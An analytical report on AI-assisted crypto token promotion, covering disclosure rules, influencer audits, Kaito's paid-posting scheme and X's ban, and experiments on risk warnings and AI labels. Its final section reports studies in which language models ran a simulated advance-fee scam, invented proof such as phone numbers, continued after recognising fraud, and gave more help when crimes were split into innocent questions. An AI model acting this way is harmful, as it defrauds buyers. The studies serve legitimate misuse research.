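Platforms' AI labeling rules mostly cover images, video and voices. When YouTube introduced its rule in 2024, it exempted scripts written with AI. X's first mandatory AI disclosure rule, announced in March 2026, covers only videos of armed conflict by creators who share in its revenue, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. A chatbot-written essay on Nodewright's compression method would need no label under either rule.

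X's rules for automated accounts would be more useful to buyers. A bot that uses X's official interface must carry an "Automated" label, name its operator and link to an account that a person manages. It may reply only to people who have engaged with it first, and AI-generated replies need X's prior approval. The Nodewright persona that argues with sceptics would break most of these rules. But its operator would probably not register it as a bot, and might avoid the official interface by using software that controls an ordinary web browser. X also prohibits this, but can enforce the ban only when it detects the software.

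### How often disclosures appear

The European Commission's 2024 sweep of influencers is the largest of three relevant audits, although it mostly covered fashion, food, travel and similar subjects. National consumer authorities checked 576 influencers and found that 97% published commercial content but only about one in five routinely disclosed it. They also found that 38% didn't use the platforms' own disclosure labels.

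Finance Watch, a public interest group in Brussels, commissioned a study of financial influencers in Germany, Spain, Czechia and Hungary. According to Rijo's *58% of finfluencer posts give weak risk warnings, Finance Watch finds* (2026), researchers at a behavioural science company examined 59 popular posts by 15 creators between April and June 2026, coding them with standard templates and a published list of persuasion techniques. They judged that creators explained the risks poorly in 34 posts (58%), and they found no creator with a licence to give financial advice.

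The posts were about investing in general, so the figure may be higher or lower for crypto. Each creator contributed three or five posts, and a creator who leaves out the risks once will probably do so again, so the sample is less informative than 59 posts by different creators. Finance Watch, which wants the European Union to ban influencer marketing of retail investments, commissioned the study to inform a coming law.

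The third audit is specifically about crypto. Adclear, which sells software for checking financial promotions, reviewed 57 of the most-viewed Instagram and TikTok posts tagged #crypto, published over a little more than a year. Lagonsin's *Most crypto social posts breach FCA rules, study finds* (2026) reports that 89% of them, or about 51, broke the FCA's rules:

| Problem | Share of the 57 posts |
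|---|---|
| No mention of risk | 56% |
| No notice of advertising, sponsorship or partnership | 54% |
| Unbalanced account of risks and rewards | 40% |
| No warning that past performance is an unreliable guide | 30% |
| Promise of guaranteed returns | 11% |
| Not "fair, clear, and not misleading" | 7% |

Adclear's own software coded the posts, and the company gains customers if firms believe violations are common. The percentages work out to about six posts that promised guaranteed returns but only four that failed the test of being fair, clear and not misleading. At least two posts must therefore have promised guaranteed profits from crypto and still passed, which suggests that the software was too lenient on some points.

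The figure for missing sponsorship notices is particularly hard to interpret because Lagonsin doesn't report how many of the posts were paid. The disclosure rate among paid posts would be 46% if all 57 posts were paid, and 100% if only the 26 with a notice were. The FCA's rules also don't cover hobbyists with no commercial interest, or foreign posts that cannot have an effect in Britain.

The missing risk warnings are better evidence because a reader can see whether a post mentions risk without knowing who paid for it. They suggest that many of the most popular crypto posts omit even a one-sentence risk warning. However, both 2026 audits selected popular posts, so they provide little evidence about networks of small automated accounts.

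### What "not financial advice" does in law

Crypto promoters often add "not financial advice" to their posts, but the phrase has little legal effect because regulators and courts look at what a person does. Under the US Investment Advisers Act, an adviser is generally someone who advises others about securities for pay as a business. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that this definition excludes publishers of genuine, regular commentary that isn't tailored to individual readers. An influencer who shows every follower the same post may benefit from that exclusion with or without a disclaimer. One who charges followers for private messages about which securities to buy is probably an adviser, even if the messages include a disclaimer.

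Most rules on token promotion apply whether or not a post gives financial advice. In Britain, "Buy Nodewright today, not financial advice" is still an inducement to invest. In the United States, Kim Kardashian included "not financial advice" and "#AD" in her post about EMAX, but the SEC still charged her with touting because she hadn't disclosed her fee.

The phrase also doesn't excuse a lie. US securities law voids any term that waives buyers' statutory rights. Courts give weight to specific warnings about a forecast, such as "we may not open the network this year, because we have not yet hired the engineers", but much less to a stock phrase. A warning about the future also can't correct a false statement about the present, such as the claim that 4,000 computers already belong to the network.

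A disclaimer can still help a promoter slightly. It may support an argument that the promoter never agreed to look after a particular follower's interests, or that a buyer who sued was unreasonable to rely on the post. It helps the buyer very little, because "not financial advice" doesn't reveal the influencer's 10 million tokens and a language model can add the phrase to every post at no cost.

### How Kaito paid for posts

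The influencer in the Nodewright example made a private deal with the issuer. Paid-posting schemes, often called InfoFi (short for "information finance"), opened such deals to almost anyone. The best known was Yaps, run by the company Kaito. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* explains that users connected their X accounts and crypto wallets to Kaito, whose AI then set how many points each post earned. Projects could have their own leaderboards, and people who promoted those projects could earn tokens.

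Lombard's *Kaito Yappers*, a guide by one of those projects, lists three things that counted towards a score:

- the volume of relevant posts
- the engagement they attracted
- their originality and depth.

Reactions from influential accounts counted more than those from unknown ones. Lumiterra, another project with a leaderboard, told users that a post might earn nothing if it attracted too little engagement or if Kaito's language model classified it as unoriginal.

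Because anyone can buy followers, rewarding insight rather than follower counts might have directed attention to people who knew the subject. But a language model can't verify from a post alone whether Nodewright has 4,000 computers. An invented detail about the compression method would probably look more original than an accurate statement that others had already posted.

The scheme also rewarded text that was cheap to produce. Suppose a post has a 2% chance of earning $1, so its expected reward is two cents. That is too little to justify a person spending ten minutes writing it. But if a language model can write and post it for a tenth of a cent, the operator makes an average of 1.9 cents per post, or $19 per thousand posts. *InfoFi is dead finally*, from the marketing newsletter theweb3marketer, similarly argues that payment encourages posts that "look like good posts to an algorithm".

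The reward system helps explain why X filled up with automated replies. ChainCatcher published a guide advising users to comment on posts by prominent accounts, because a reaction from one of them earned many points. Money could also influence which projects received attention. People who staked KAITO, the company's token, had a say in which projects got leaderboards, according to Four Pillars' *Moneyballing InfoFi*.

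Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, admitted that the leaderboard had "swayed too far into allowing noise and farming", as blocmates' *Kaito AI Just Declared War on Bots and Low-Effort Content* reported. To reduce both, Kaito introduced minimum reputation scores and later tried other filters and higher thresholds. But in January 2026 Hu acknowledged that low-quality posts and spam had largely remained across crypto. He blamed this on changes to X's algorithm and on rival schemes with weaker standards.

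Nodewright's issuer could replace the influencer with a leaderboard and divide the same 10 million tokens equally among 2,000 people. Each would get 5,000 tokens, worth $20 at the peak price of $0.004. Each would also have tokens to sell and a payment to disclose, but an investigator would have little reason to bring a case over one person's undisclosed $20.

The schemes apparently grew large even though X's own rules prohibited the posts they paid for. X had banned paid crypto posts since June 2024, and an earlier version of its *Paid Partnerships policy* treated "other rewards or incentives" as payment for a post, which would seem to include tokens from a leaderboard.

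### X's ban and what followed

On 15 January 2026, X ended the schemes' access to its API, the interface through which outside software reads and publishes posts. AlexaBlockchain explained that without this access, projects could struggle to track posts, confirm engagement and pay rewards at scale. X also banned the Kaito Yappers community, which had 157,000 members, not all of whom were necessarily posting. X's *Developer Policy* bars services that use its API from paying people to post, reply, like or follow.

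KAITO had fallen 14.5% to $0.59 when The Block reported the news. Spirkovski's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* gave a fall of 15.36% to $0.57, and The Defiant's *The Year of Slop* put it at nearly 20%. By The Block's figures, the token was worth about $0.69 before the announcement, already 76% below its February 2025 peak of $2.88, so the ban can explain only a small part of the total decline. Its effect may still have been larger than that ten-cent drop, because The Defiant reported that companies seemed to have known about the decision beforehand, and people with that knowledge could have sold early.

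The schemes changed quickly. Cookie DAO closed its paid-posting service, Snaps, and Unchained (2026) reported that Xeet, another such service, had stopped all campaigns. Kaito ended Yaps and announced Kaito Studio, where brands choose creators who meet set criteria. Kaito planned to include YouTube and TikTok, where X's ban doesn't apply.

According to *Kaito After YAPS* (2026), a post on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, Kaito also moved towards prediction markets on "mindshare", a project's share of online attention. Such markets could bring back the original problem, because someone who had bet that Nodewright would get more attention could profit by running fifty bots, without owning any tokens or being paid for any posts.

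It is hard to tell whether the ban reduced spam. The most quoted figure comes from CryptoQuant's founder, who counted 7.75 million automated crypto posts on 9 January, six days before the ban. Spirkovski adds that this was an increase of 1,224%, which implies a normal level of about 585,000 a day. CryptoQuant attributed the spike to paid posting, but Yaps had been running for more than a year, so its existence alone doesn't explain a thirteenfold rise on one day. BlockEden.xyz claims that Kaito took in more than 200 million crypto-related posts a day, which is also hard to reconcile with these numbers, even though that total includes posts from Telegram and another social network, Farcaster.

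No comparable count appears to exist for the weeks after the ban, perhaps partly because of X's own rules. Its *Developer Policy* forbids API users to calculate how many posts appear each day, and they need X's written permission to publish research on content that breaks its rules. X therefore knows whether its ban worked, but most people who might check can't publish their results. European law gives some researchers a separate route to the data.

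Evidence from Farcaster, which has tried several kinds of token reward, suggests that X was right about the incentive. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) found that the rewards raised the quantity of posts much more than their quality.

### Fake personas and borrowed names

Some promoters make money without a leaderboard. In March 2026 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT exposed a network of more than ten X accounts with AI-generated personas. The accounts posted sensational misinformation about war to attract followers, then steered them towards pump-and-dump schemes and fake giveaways. The network made a six-figure profit, according to *AI-Generated Fake Personas Drive Viral Crypto Scams on X*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's public record of AI incidents. The entry doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

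A filter that looks for crypto promotion can miss the early stages of a scheme like this one, because the personas were posting about something else while they built an audience. X's penalty for unlabelled war videos, which is to cut accounts off from revenue sharing, would also not have affected their income from tokens.

Other promoters borrow a company's reputation. Sandmark's *Claude, What Is 'Claud'?* (2026) described tokens named "OpenAI" and "Claud" that traded on the Base blockchain and rose on the trending lists of CoinMarketCap, a website that tracks token prices. The tokens' pages linked to the AI companies' real websites or social media accounts. Prices shot up on very little trading and then collapsed. For two of the tokens, a single wallet held exactly 80% of the supply, more than the 68% that Nodewright's issuer and promoter hold at the start. Sandmark cautioned that these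 patterns didn't prove wrongdoing or show that one person was behind all the tokens.

Some of the pages also displayed reassuring results from security scans. CoinMarketCap explained that such tools assess how a token's program works, not who created it. A clean scan of the "OpenAI" token may therefore be accurate without showing whether OpenAI is involved.

CoinMarketCap's service automatically lists more than 50 million assets, most of which nobody has checked. The company says it investigates reported assets and adds warnings when it finds risks. Without hiring engineers, it could also keep any page that uses a well-known company's name off the trending list until that company confirms the connection. Base responded that anyone can create a token on its blockchain without permission. Price websites may therefore be the only practical place for such a check.

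### Removing the payment or labelling the post

A label tells readers that someone paid for a post or that AI wrote it, but the author still gets the money. Removing the payment affects whether the author writes the post. For the example post with a 2% chance of earning $1, the expected reward falls to zero, so even a text that costs a tenth of a cent is no longer worth writing. X can remove the payment without knowing whether the post is true, or who or what wrote it.

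The ban works only on people who were posting for that reward. It doesn't stop issuers that run their own bots, holders who want a higher price or the network that ZachXBT exposed, because they make money by selling tokens, which X can't prevent. A project could also get around the ban by asking posters to send it links and paying them through Telegram, though it would have to check thousands of posts without the API.

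Labels can discourage deception if the platform applies them itself. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) found that accounts with misleading locations became less active after X began showing where accounts were based. Only 1.8% of the original posts in that study were classified as crypto-related, and the true share is probably lower because the keyword list included "moon", "dip" and "pool". X could display a location without the account's cooperation, but it usually learns about a private payment only if the creator declares it.

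About six weeks after the ban, X allowed labelled crypto promotions again in most countries. The two decisions are compatible, since a sponsor that hires ten named creators can read what they write, while an open leaderboard pays thousands of strangers. But X isn't a neutral judge of who should pay for posts, because it stopped other companies from paying while it was expanding its own payments. Social Media Today reports that X increased the revenue it shares with creators in 2026 and offered cash prizes for the best-performing articles. Hu had named both AI tools and X's payments to creators as causes of the low-quality posts on Kaito.

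AlexaBlockchain objected that a single company could shut down an entire business model overnight. The concern is reasonable, especially since the company has changed its rules on paid crypto posts twice since 2024. Advertising bans also affect honest projects. A real network of volunteers that can't advertise its token on Google may hire an influencer instead, which moves the promotion from a channel that reviewers can screen to one they mostly can't.

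However, Kaito had a year to solve the problem and didn't. Many crypto users welcomed the end of the schemes, and Alex Svanevik, who runs the crypto data company Nansen, described the ban as a rescue. Honest projects can still post about their own work for free.

Platforms would have a weaker case for removing technical claims they judged to be false. X can see that an app pays for posts, but it has no better access to Nodewright's server than anyone else. A promoter with fifty accounts could also report the sceptics' posts as misinformation, and a reviewer with a few minutes to decide might remove them.

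## Experiments on disclosures, risk warnings and AI labels

A label or warning protects buyers only if they notice it, understand it and change what they do. Researchers have run experiments measuring whether people notice a message, understand it, trust the promoter less and invest less, though rarely all in the same study and almost never with people's own savings. A message that succeeds on one of these outcomes can fail on another. In one large British test, most people who saw the most effective warnings still advised a friend to put money into a high-risk investment.

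### Noticing and understanding a risk warning

That test helped the FCA design its rules for high-risk investments. In *Going beyond 'capital at risk'*, Delias, Farghly and colleagues (2022) showed 14,250 people two mock advertisements on an investment website. The first was for stocks and carried the standard small-print warning, "Your capital is at risk". The second was for either crypto or crowdfunding, which here meant investing in young companies through a website.

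The researchers randomly varied the warning on the second advertisement. Some people saw the standard warning, and some saw the same words in larger text on a red background. The rest saw a new warning, also on red, that they could lose all their money and were unlikely to be protected, with a link to a two-minute summary. One version of the new warning opened with "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all your money", which is close to the warning Britain now requires. Another appealed to fear, and a third included how few British adults owned the investment.

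About a third of the people who saw only small-print warnings missed both of them. Enlarging the text helped, but up to 17% still missed both.

The new wording raised the chance of answering a question about the risks correctly by 6 to 10 percentage points. For crypto, larger text alone made no difference to understanding. Delias and colleagues suggest that most people already thought crypto was risky, so making a familiar warning more prominent told them nothing new. The other results for crypto were:

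| Outcome | Standard warning | Change with the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rated crypto's risk at least 8 out of 10 | 71% | Up 13 to 17 points |
| Advised a friend to buy some crypto | About 70% (calculated) | Down 7 to 10 points |
| Average amount advised, out of £16,000 | £1,608 | Down £423 to £522 |

A cut of roughly 30% in the amount is substantial for two or three sentences of text. But the imaginary friend was saving for a deposit on a house they planned to buy within a couple of years, so crypto was plainly a poor choice. The participants also risked nothing by giving bad advice. Real buyers who have watched a token double in price may be harder to deter.

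The new wording on the risky product also led people to rate stocks as less risky than other participants did, although the stocks advertisement hadn't changed. In the crowdfunding group, the share who rated the risk of stocks at 6 or more fell from 59% to as low as 46%. An earlier FCA study found no such effect, and the contrast between the products may have been unusually strong here because people compared only two.

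None of these warnings dealt with a technical claim, so they would give a Nodewright buyer no reason to doubt the 4,000 computers.

Rewording a warning can also lead people to invest more. The *Risk Warnings Summary Report* (2024), from the British industry body TISA, tested a warning for mainstream investments that also mentioned long-run returns. The warning raised the amount invested by 21% among women and 7% among men. That may be a good result for a diversified fund, but it shows why regulators prescribe the text for crypto. An issuer allowed to write its own warning could generate twenty versions with a language model and keep the one that sold the most tokens.

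### Telling people that crypto is regulated

Under Britain's new licensing regime, crypto firms will be able to tell customers that the FCA regulates them. *Cryptoasset Regulation and Consumer Decision-Making* (Belton, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested how people might react by asking 10,817 people to divide an imaginary £1,000 between cash, Bitcoin and three other investments. One group read that crypto was unregulated, and a second read only that the FCA regulated it. A third group also read which protections would and wouldn't apply, and a fourth got further information about how Bitcoin works and its risks.

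People who learned that crypto was regulated put more money into it, which they took from other investments rather than from cash. Many wrongly believed they had protections such as compensation if a firm failed. Explaining the limits of regulation reduced this misunderstanding, but many people still held it.

The experiment can't show why demand rose. Participants may have taken regulation as an endorsement, or valued the rules that did apply. Either way, a true statement about regulation could make a platform's customers more willing to buy the tokens it lists, even if nobody has checked those tokens' technical claims. The fraudulent AI trading platforms relied on a similar confusion when they sent investors genuine company registrations.

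### Making people wait, declare or pass a test

The FCA also tested friction, meaning steps that slow a buyer down. In *Pausing, reading, and reflecting*, Farghly, Hayes and colleagues (2022) had 4,008 people simulate investing £200 on a mock crowdfunding site. Some saw a short Q&A about the risks. Others saw the same text and also had to tick boxes or type how much they were prepared to lose. A final group typed the amount and then saw a pop-up warning that used their name.

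The FCA's *To certify or not to certify* (2022) measured what people did with a little money at stake. Researchers gave 8,094 people 30 pence each and offered them the chance to earn up to £3 from a property bond if they certified that they were wealthy or experienced investors. A separate survey suggested that only 16% qualified, but 53% of those who went through the ordinary process certified that they did. Each further group went through all the previous group's steps plus one more.

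| What the site added | Outcome | Change from the ordinary process |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about risk | Correct answers | Up 8.3 points |
| Tick boxes or typing as well | Correct answers | No significant further change |
| Typing and a personal pop-up as well | Correct answers | Up 14.1 points in total |
| Boxes to tick for each criterion | People certifying | Down 5.2 points |
| A request for details as evidence | People certifying | Down 18.8 points in total |
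| Simpler text, then a time delay | People certifying | No significant further change |

The two experiments suggest that information and friction have different effects. In the first, people learned about the risks mostly from the text and little from the extra clicks. Even the pop-up seems to have worked mainly by getting more people to open a page of further information. In the second, people changed their behaviour when they had to write down an income or a job they didn't have. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this made it harder to lie and still feel honest, though it may simply have been a nuisance.

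About a third of the people who were asked for evidence still certified, twice the share who should have qualified. The estimate also counts everyone who quit partway through as deciding not to certify. That is reasonable if real customers would leave the site at that point, but the effect could disappear if everyone who quit would have certified.

The time delay had almost no additional effect, but this is weak evidence against Britain's 24-hour wait. The delay happened within a single online session, so participants had no chance to think about the decision overnight, read what sceptics said or see the price collapse. The delay group had also already faced the request for evidence, which may have discouraged everyone who was easily put off.

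No published study appears to have measured whether the 24-hour wait or the appropriateness test reduces crypto purchases or losses. The best evidence since 2023 concerns compliance. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) reports on visits to a sample of firms. All of the firms made new customers wait at least 24 hours, but some let them deposit money during the wait without explaining the withdrawal fee. Customers who have already deposited money may feel committed to buying.

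The appropriateness tests were worse. In one, "all of the above" was correct every time it appeared, and in another the right answer was always much longer than the others. Some firms gave customers points just for saying they knew a lot. Most firms also let people buy specific crypto products without showing that the products were appropriate for them. Even a well-designed test is now easier to pass without understanding the material, because customers can paste the questions into a chatbot.

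Some firms had also undermined the request for evidence, the step that worked best in the FCA's experiment. If a customer entered figures that didn't fit the chosen investor category, the app encouraged them to change the answer, which gave them a hint about what to type, and it kept no record of the original. A firm that earns fees from trading has little reason to make these steps effective, so a regulator needs to check how each one works as well as whether it exists.

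The same review covered firms' duty to investigate a token before promoting it, a duty that doesn't depend on the customer's understanding. One firm promoted fewer than 10% of the tokens it reviewed, and a few had specialists examine the code. The weakest firms appeared to accept what issuers told them. A firm that asked Nodewright for its operating records would protect every customer, including those who never read a warning.

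Exchanges could test the wait fairly easily by randomly assigning new customers to wait one, three or seven days and comparing their purchases and losses over the following months. To measure whether people read the risk summary, they could copy a method from an experiment described in the Institute for the Fiduciary Standard's *How Mere Presence and Mandatory Waiting Periods Affect Consumer Decisions with Disclosures* (2018). The disclosure in that experiment included a paragraph telling participants to initial it if they wanted to hear about better-paid studies, which only people who read the paragraph would know to do.

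### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Unlike risk warnings, payment disclosures concern the speaker rather than the product. The best-known experiment on such disclosures, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), suggests that they can make matters worse. Some participants estimated the value of coins in a jar, with advice from others who could see the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. The researchers varied whether the estimators learned how their adviser was paid.

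Disclosure led the estimators to discount biased advice less than they should have, and the advisers to exaggerate more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel a fair warning gives them moral permission to mislead, and that they may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in further experiments.

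Suppose the Nodewright influencer privately expects the price to rise by 10%. While the fee is secret, the influencer predicts 30% and followers believe it. After disclosing the fee, the influencer predicts 60%, and followers discount that by a third, to 40%. Even though they allowed for the disclosed fee, their estimate is now further from the influencer's private expectation than it was before.

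In experiments that Sunita Sah and colleagues published in 2013, disclosure reduced people's trust in advice but often increased the pressure they felt to follow it, because rejecting the advice could look like an accusation of dishonesty. This pressure seems unlikely to matter when someone scrolls past a stranger's post, but it might in a small Telegram group where the promoter knows the members by name.

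*Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, also uses coin jars, but tests whether the result holds in markets where advisers have a reputation to protect. It concludes that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is unlikely to keep the operator of fifty disposable personas honest, because that operator, unlike a well-known influencer, has no reputation to lose.

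Some experiments find that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. Cain is defending an earlier finding, but the objection applies well to tokens. A paid influencer may sincerely believe in Nodewright, and followers who have enjoyed the influencer's posts for years have little reason to take "#ad" as an admission of lying. Disclosing a holding might even help sell the token, because owning 10 million tokens can look like confidence in the project.

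The experiment closest to a sponsored token post comes from Canada, where the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) had 1,465 social media users trade in an online simulation. Some of them saw posts promoting particular assets, and nearly 24% of those who did bought a promoted asset. GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, the OSC's investor website, puts the figure at nearly 40%, compared with about 10% among people who didn't see the posts.

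The lower figure fits the group results, since 21% of investors and 29% of non-investors bought, or about 24% of the whole sample. The higher figure may describe people who saw the posts without added protection.

The OSC found that disclosing a promoter's possible biases and conflicts of interest reduced the posts' influence. Adding a risk warning and "inoculation", a short lesson in advance about misleading tactics, didn't reduce it further. According to Investment Executive, 21.7% of people who received all three protections still bought a promoted asset. The protections prevented almost half of the purchases if the rate without them was 40%, but few if it was 24%. In either case, people with all three still bought about twice as often as people who had never seen the posts.

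This experiment is better evidence about influencers than the coin-jar experiment because participants had to make trades. But the text of the posts was fixed, so it couldn't show whether disclosure makes promoters exaggerate more. Any such effect may be larger with language models, which let a promoter make every later post more enthusiastic with no extra effort.

### Labelling text as AI-generated

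An AI label gives readers less information than a payment disclosure because it doesn't reveal whether the speaker gains from persuading them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it and rated their support again. The policies included paying college athletes and importing drugs.

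GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told a third of the participants that the author was an expert AI model, told another third that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no information about the author.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. Support rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among people who saw no label, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. So the label might have reduced persuasion slightly, but probably by no more than about a fifth. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they planned to share it.

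People noticed and understood the AI label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed that AI had written the message. The message still persuaded them. Among older participants, however, it was about 3 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label.

Other studies had different results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) covers one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human one. In another, people disliked vaccine messages labelled as AI-written and preferred messages attributed to human authorities. In a third, readers thought an AI adviser was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. In a further study, where the messages matched each reader's personality, the penalty for an AI label was minimal. A promoter could attempt the same matching with a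 language model.

Most of this work concerns politics, health or news, and three differences matter for tokens:

- The participants had nothing to lose by being persuaded. People who are about to spend their savings may take more notice of a label, or may be too excited by a rising price to care.
- Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people held strong views, much as few buyers have a prior view on compression methods. The lack of effect may therefore transfer fairly well to technical claims.
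- Some buyers of AI tokens are attracted by the machine itself, as the popularity of Truth Terminal and aixbt showed. For them, "written by our AI agent" could work as an advertisement.

The label in the experiment also described the model as an expert. A plain "AI-generated" notice might reduce trust more, but promoters who could choose the wording would use the expert description.

Labels could also make unlabelled posts more believable. If honest firms label their AI text, readers may assume that a persona without a label is a person. The FCA's experiment gives some reason to worry, since a strong warning on one product made the product beside it look safer. Gallegos and colleagues didn't show participants a mixture of labelled and unlabelled messages. When there was no label, 39% of their participants thought a person had written the text, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure.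 If labels became common, some doubtful readers might start to trust posts like those of the fox8 accounts, whose operator would not have labelled them.

### Disclosure as a basis for prosecution

A duty to disclose can help regulators even if readers ignore the disclosures. The SEC can punish a hidden payment, as it did in the celebrity touting cases, without proving that the post was false or that any follower relied on it.

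An article published by the Canadian Bar Association defends the duty on the more traditional ground that small investors can't make informed decisions if they don't know a promoter's motives. The experiments only partly support this, because people who learn the motives often use that information poorly.

Promoters' behaviour suggests that disclosure has some effect on buyers. Justin Sun allegedly told celebrities to keep their payments secret, which would gain a promoter little if a visible fee made no difference to sales. Some promoters may hide fees for other reasons, such as tax or embarrassment. But an influencer who would be embarrassed to reveal a fee may turn it down if the law requires disclosure, which protects followers whether or not they would have read the notice. Journalists, exchanges and sceptics can also use a disclosure that most followers skip.

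This defence is limited because an influencer who discloses the fee properly has satisfied the touting rule, even if the audience understood little. The coin-jar experiments suggest that some influencers will exaggerate more after disclosing. The duty to disclose is a threat only while a regulator is willing to enforce it and can find the person who received the money.

Disclosure can also take the place of stronger measures. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it. The SEC's proposed rules for token issuers likewise rely on disclosure of any limits on insiders' sales, although a mandatory holding period would also protect buyers who never read the disclosure.

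The argument from prosecution is weaker for AI labels. A payment leaves a record on the blockchain or at a bank, but a paragraph about Nodewright's compression method may carry no sign of who or what wrote it. Without the promoter's chat logs, a regulator would struggle to prove that the text needed a label. Under European law, the promoter could also answer that a person had checked the text and taken responsibility for it.

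## Experiments on language models that write or detect false financial claims

Disclosures and labels reach buyers only after a promotion is published. Developers can try to prevent misleading promotions by training their models to refuse to write them, and platforms and regulators can use software to find those that still appear. Researchers have tested both approaches, but rarely on posts about tokens.

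### More facts, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on persuasion by language models. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement out of 100 before and after the conversation. After comparing another model's accuracy ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, the researchers used that model to rate 466,769 claims.

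Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than either. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The extra facts were also less reliable:

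| Model | Accurate claims under other instructions | Accurate claims when told to supply facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts may make false claims because it runs out of true ones.

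These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are out of date. But the pattern closely resembles technical hype. A post that gives Nodewright's number of computers, its percentage saving and the name of its compression method looks well supported, and a reader would need days to check it all. Fluent wording makes such a post more convincing because people have few other reliable signs of expertise, as *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) notes. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) compares easily produced, convincing text to newly printed money, because each piece becomes weaker evidence as the amount grows.

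Results from political experiments may not apply to investment. Participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds, as in the experiments on AI labels. They also talked for nine minutes on average, while a token buyer may glance at a post for a few seconds. But a long conversation isn't essential, since the reported differences imply that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about seven points.

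### Persuading people to invest

A Google DeepMind experiment resembles token promotion more closely. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About 3,300 of them did a financial task, in which they divided imaginary money between a steady fund and a risky one that invested in fields such as AI and robotics. Some then talked with the model, which argued for one of the funds, while the rest read cards that favoured one. Afterwards, participants could keep a small real bonus (£1 in Britain, $1 in the United States) or stake it on their chosen strategy.

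In one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

| Outcome (percentages calculated from the published counts) | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund, among those who first preferred the other | 35% | 62% | 65% |
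| Staked some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |

The small differences between the two AI groups could be due to chance, so a promoter may not need a model that lies or manipulates. That would make laws that require a false statement harder to apply. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have let people engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. The Nodewright persona that answers questions at length could have the same advantage.

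The experiment doesn't show that models push people into bad investments, since the model argued for the steady fund as well as the risky one. The bonus was also tiny, and the effect on it was much smaller than on imaginary money.

### Whether models refuse

Most models in a recent test carried out a simple scam. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play an online seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The instructions described the job without calling it a scam. The same model played the buyer, who ranged from trusting to wary. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying the fee, at a computing cost of about 2.5 cents per payment.

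xAI's Grok refused every time, and Meta's Muse stopped selling and warned the buyer in almost half of its conversations. The other eight models played the seller nearly every time, but some of them still protected the buyer. Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to take payment on delivery, which defeats the scam. A count of refusals alone would have missed this.

Wary buyers, who wanted proof that the seller was a real person, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the model complied. Some models persuaded them by inventing the proof. Kimi, a Chinese model, made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations and was paid in all 16. A Nodewright persona could do the same when a sceptic asks to speak to one of the volunteers.

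Models sometimes carried out the scam even when they recognised it. Squire found signs of recognition in 472 conversations, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them. But all the buyers were models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people, and none of the conversations involved selling an investment.

The UK AI Security Institute's results were much more reassuring. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses. Only 5.6% of the answers contained material that a criminal could use immediately. The figure was 22.5% for models whose safeguards had been removed.

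Mai and colleagues asked models for help planning and carrying out crimes, while Squire gave models an ordinary-looking job. Mai and colleagues got more help when they broke a crime into innocent-sounding questions. Token promotion is closer to Squire's test, since writing a white paper or a beginner's guide is legitimate work.

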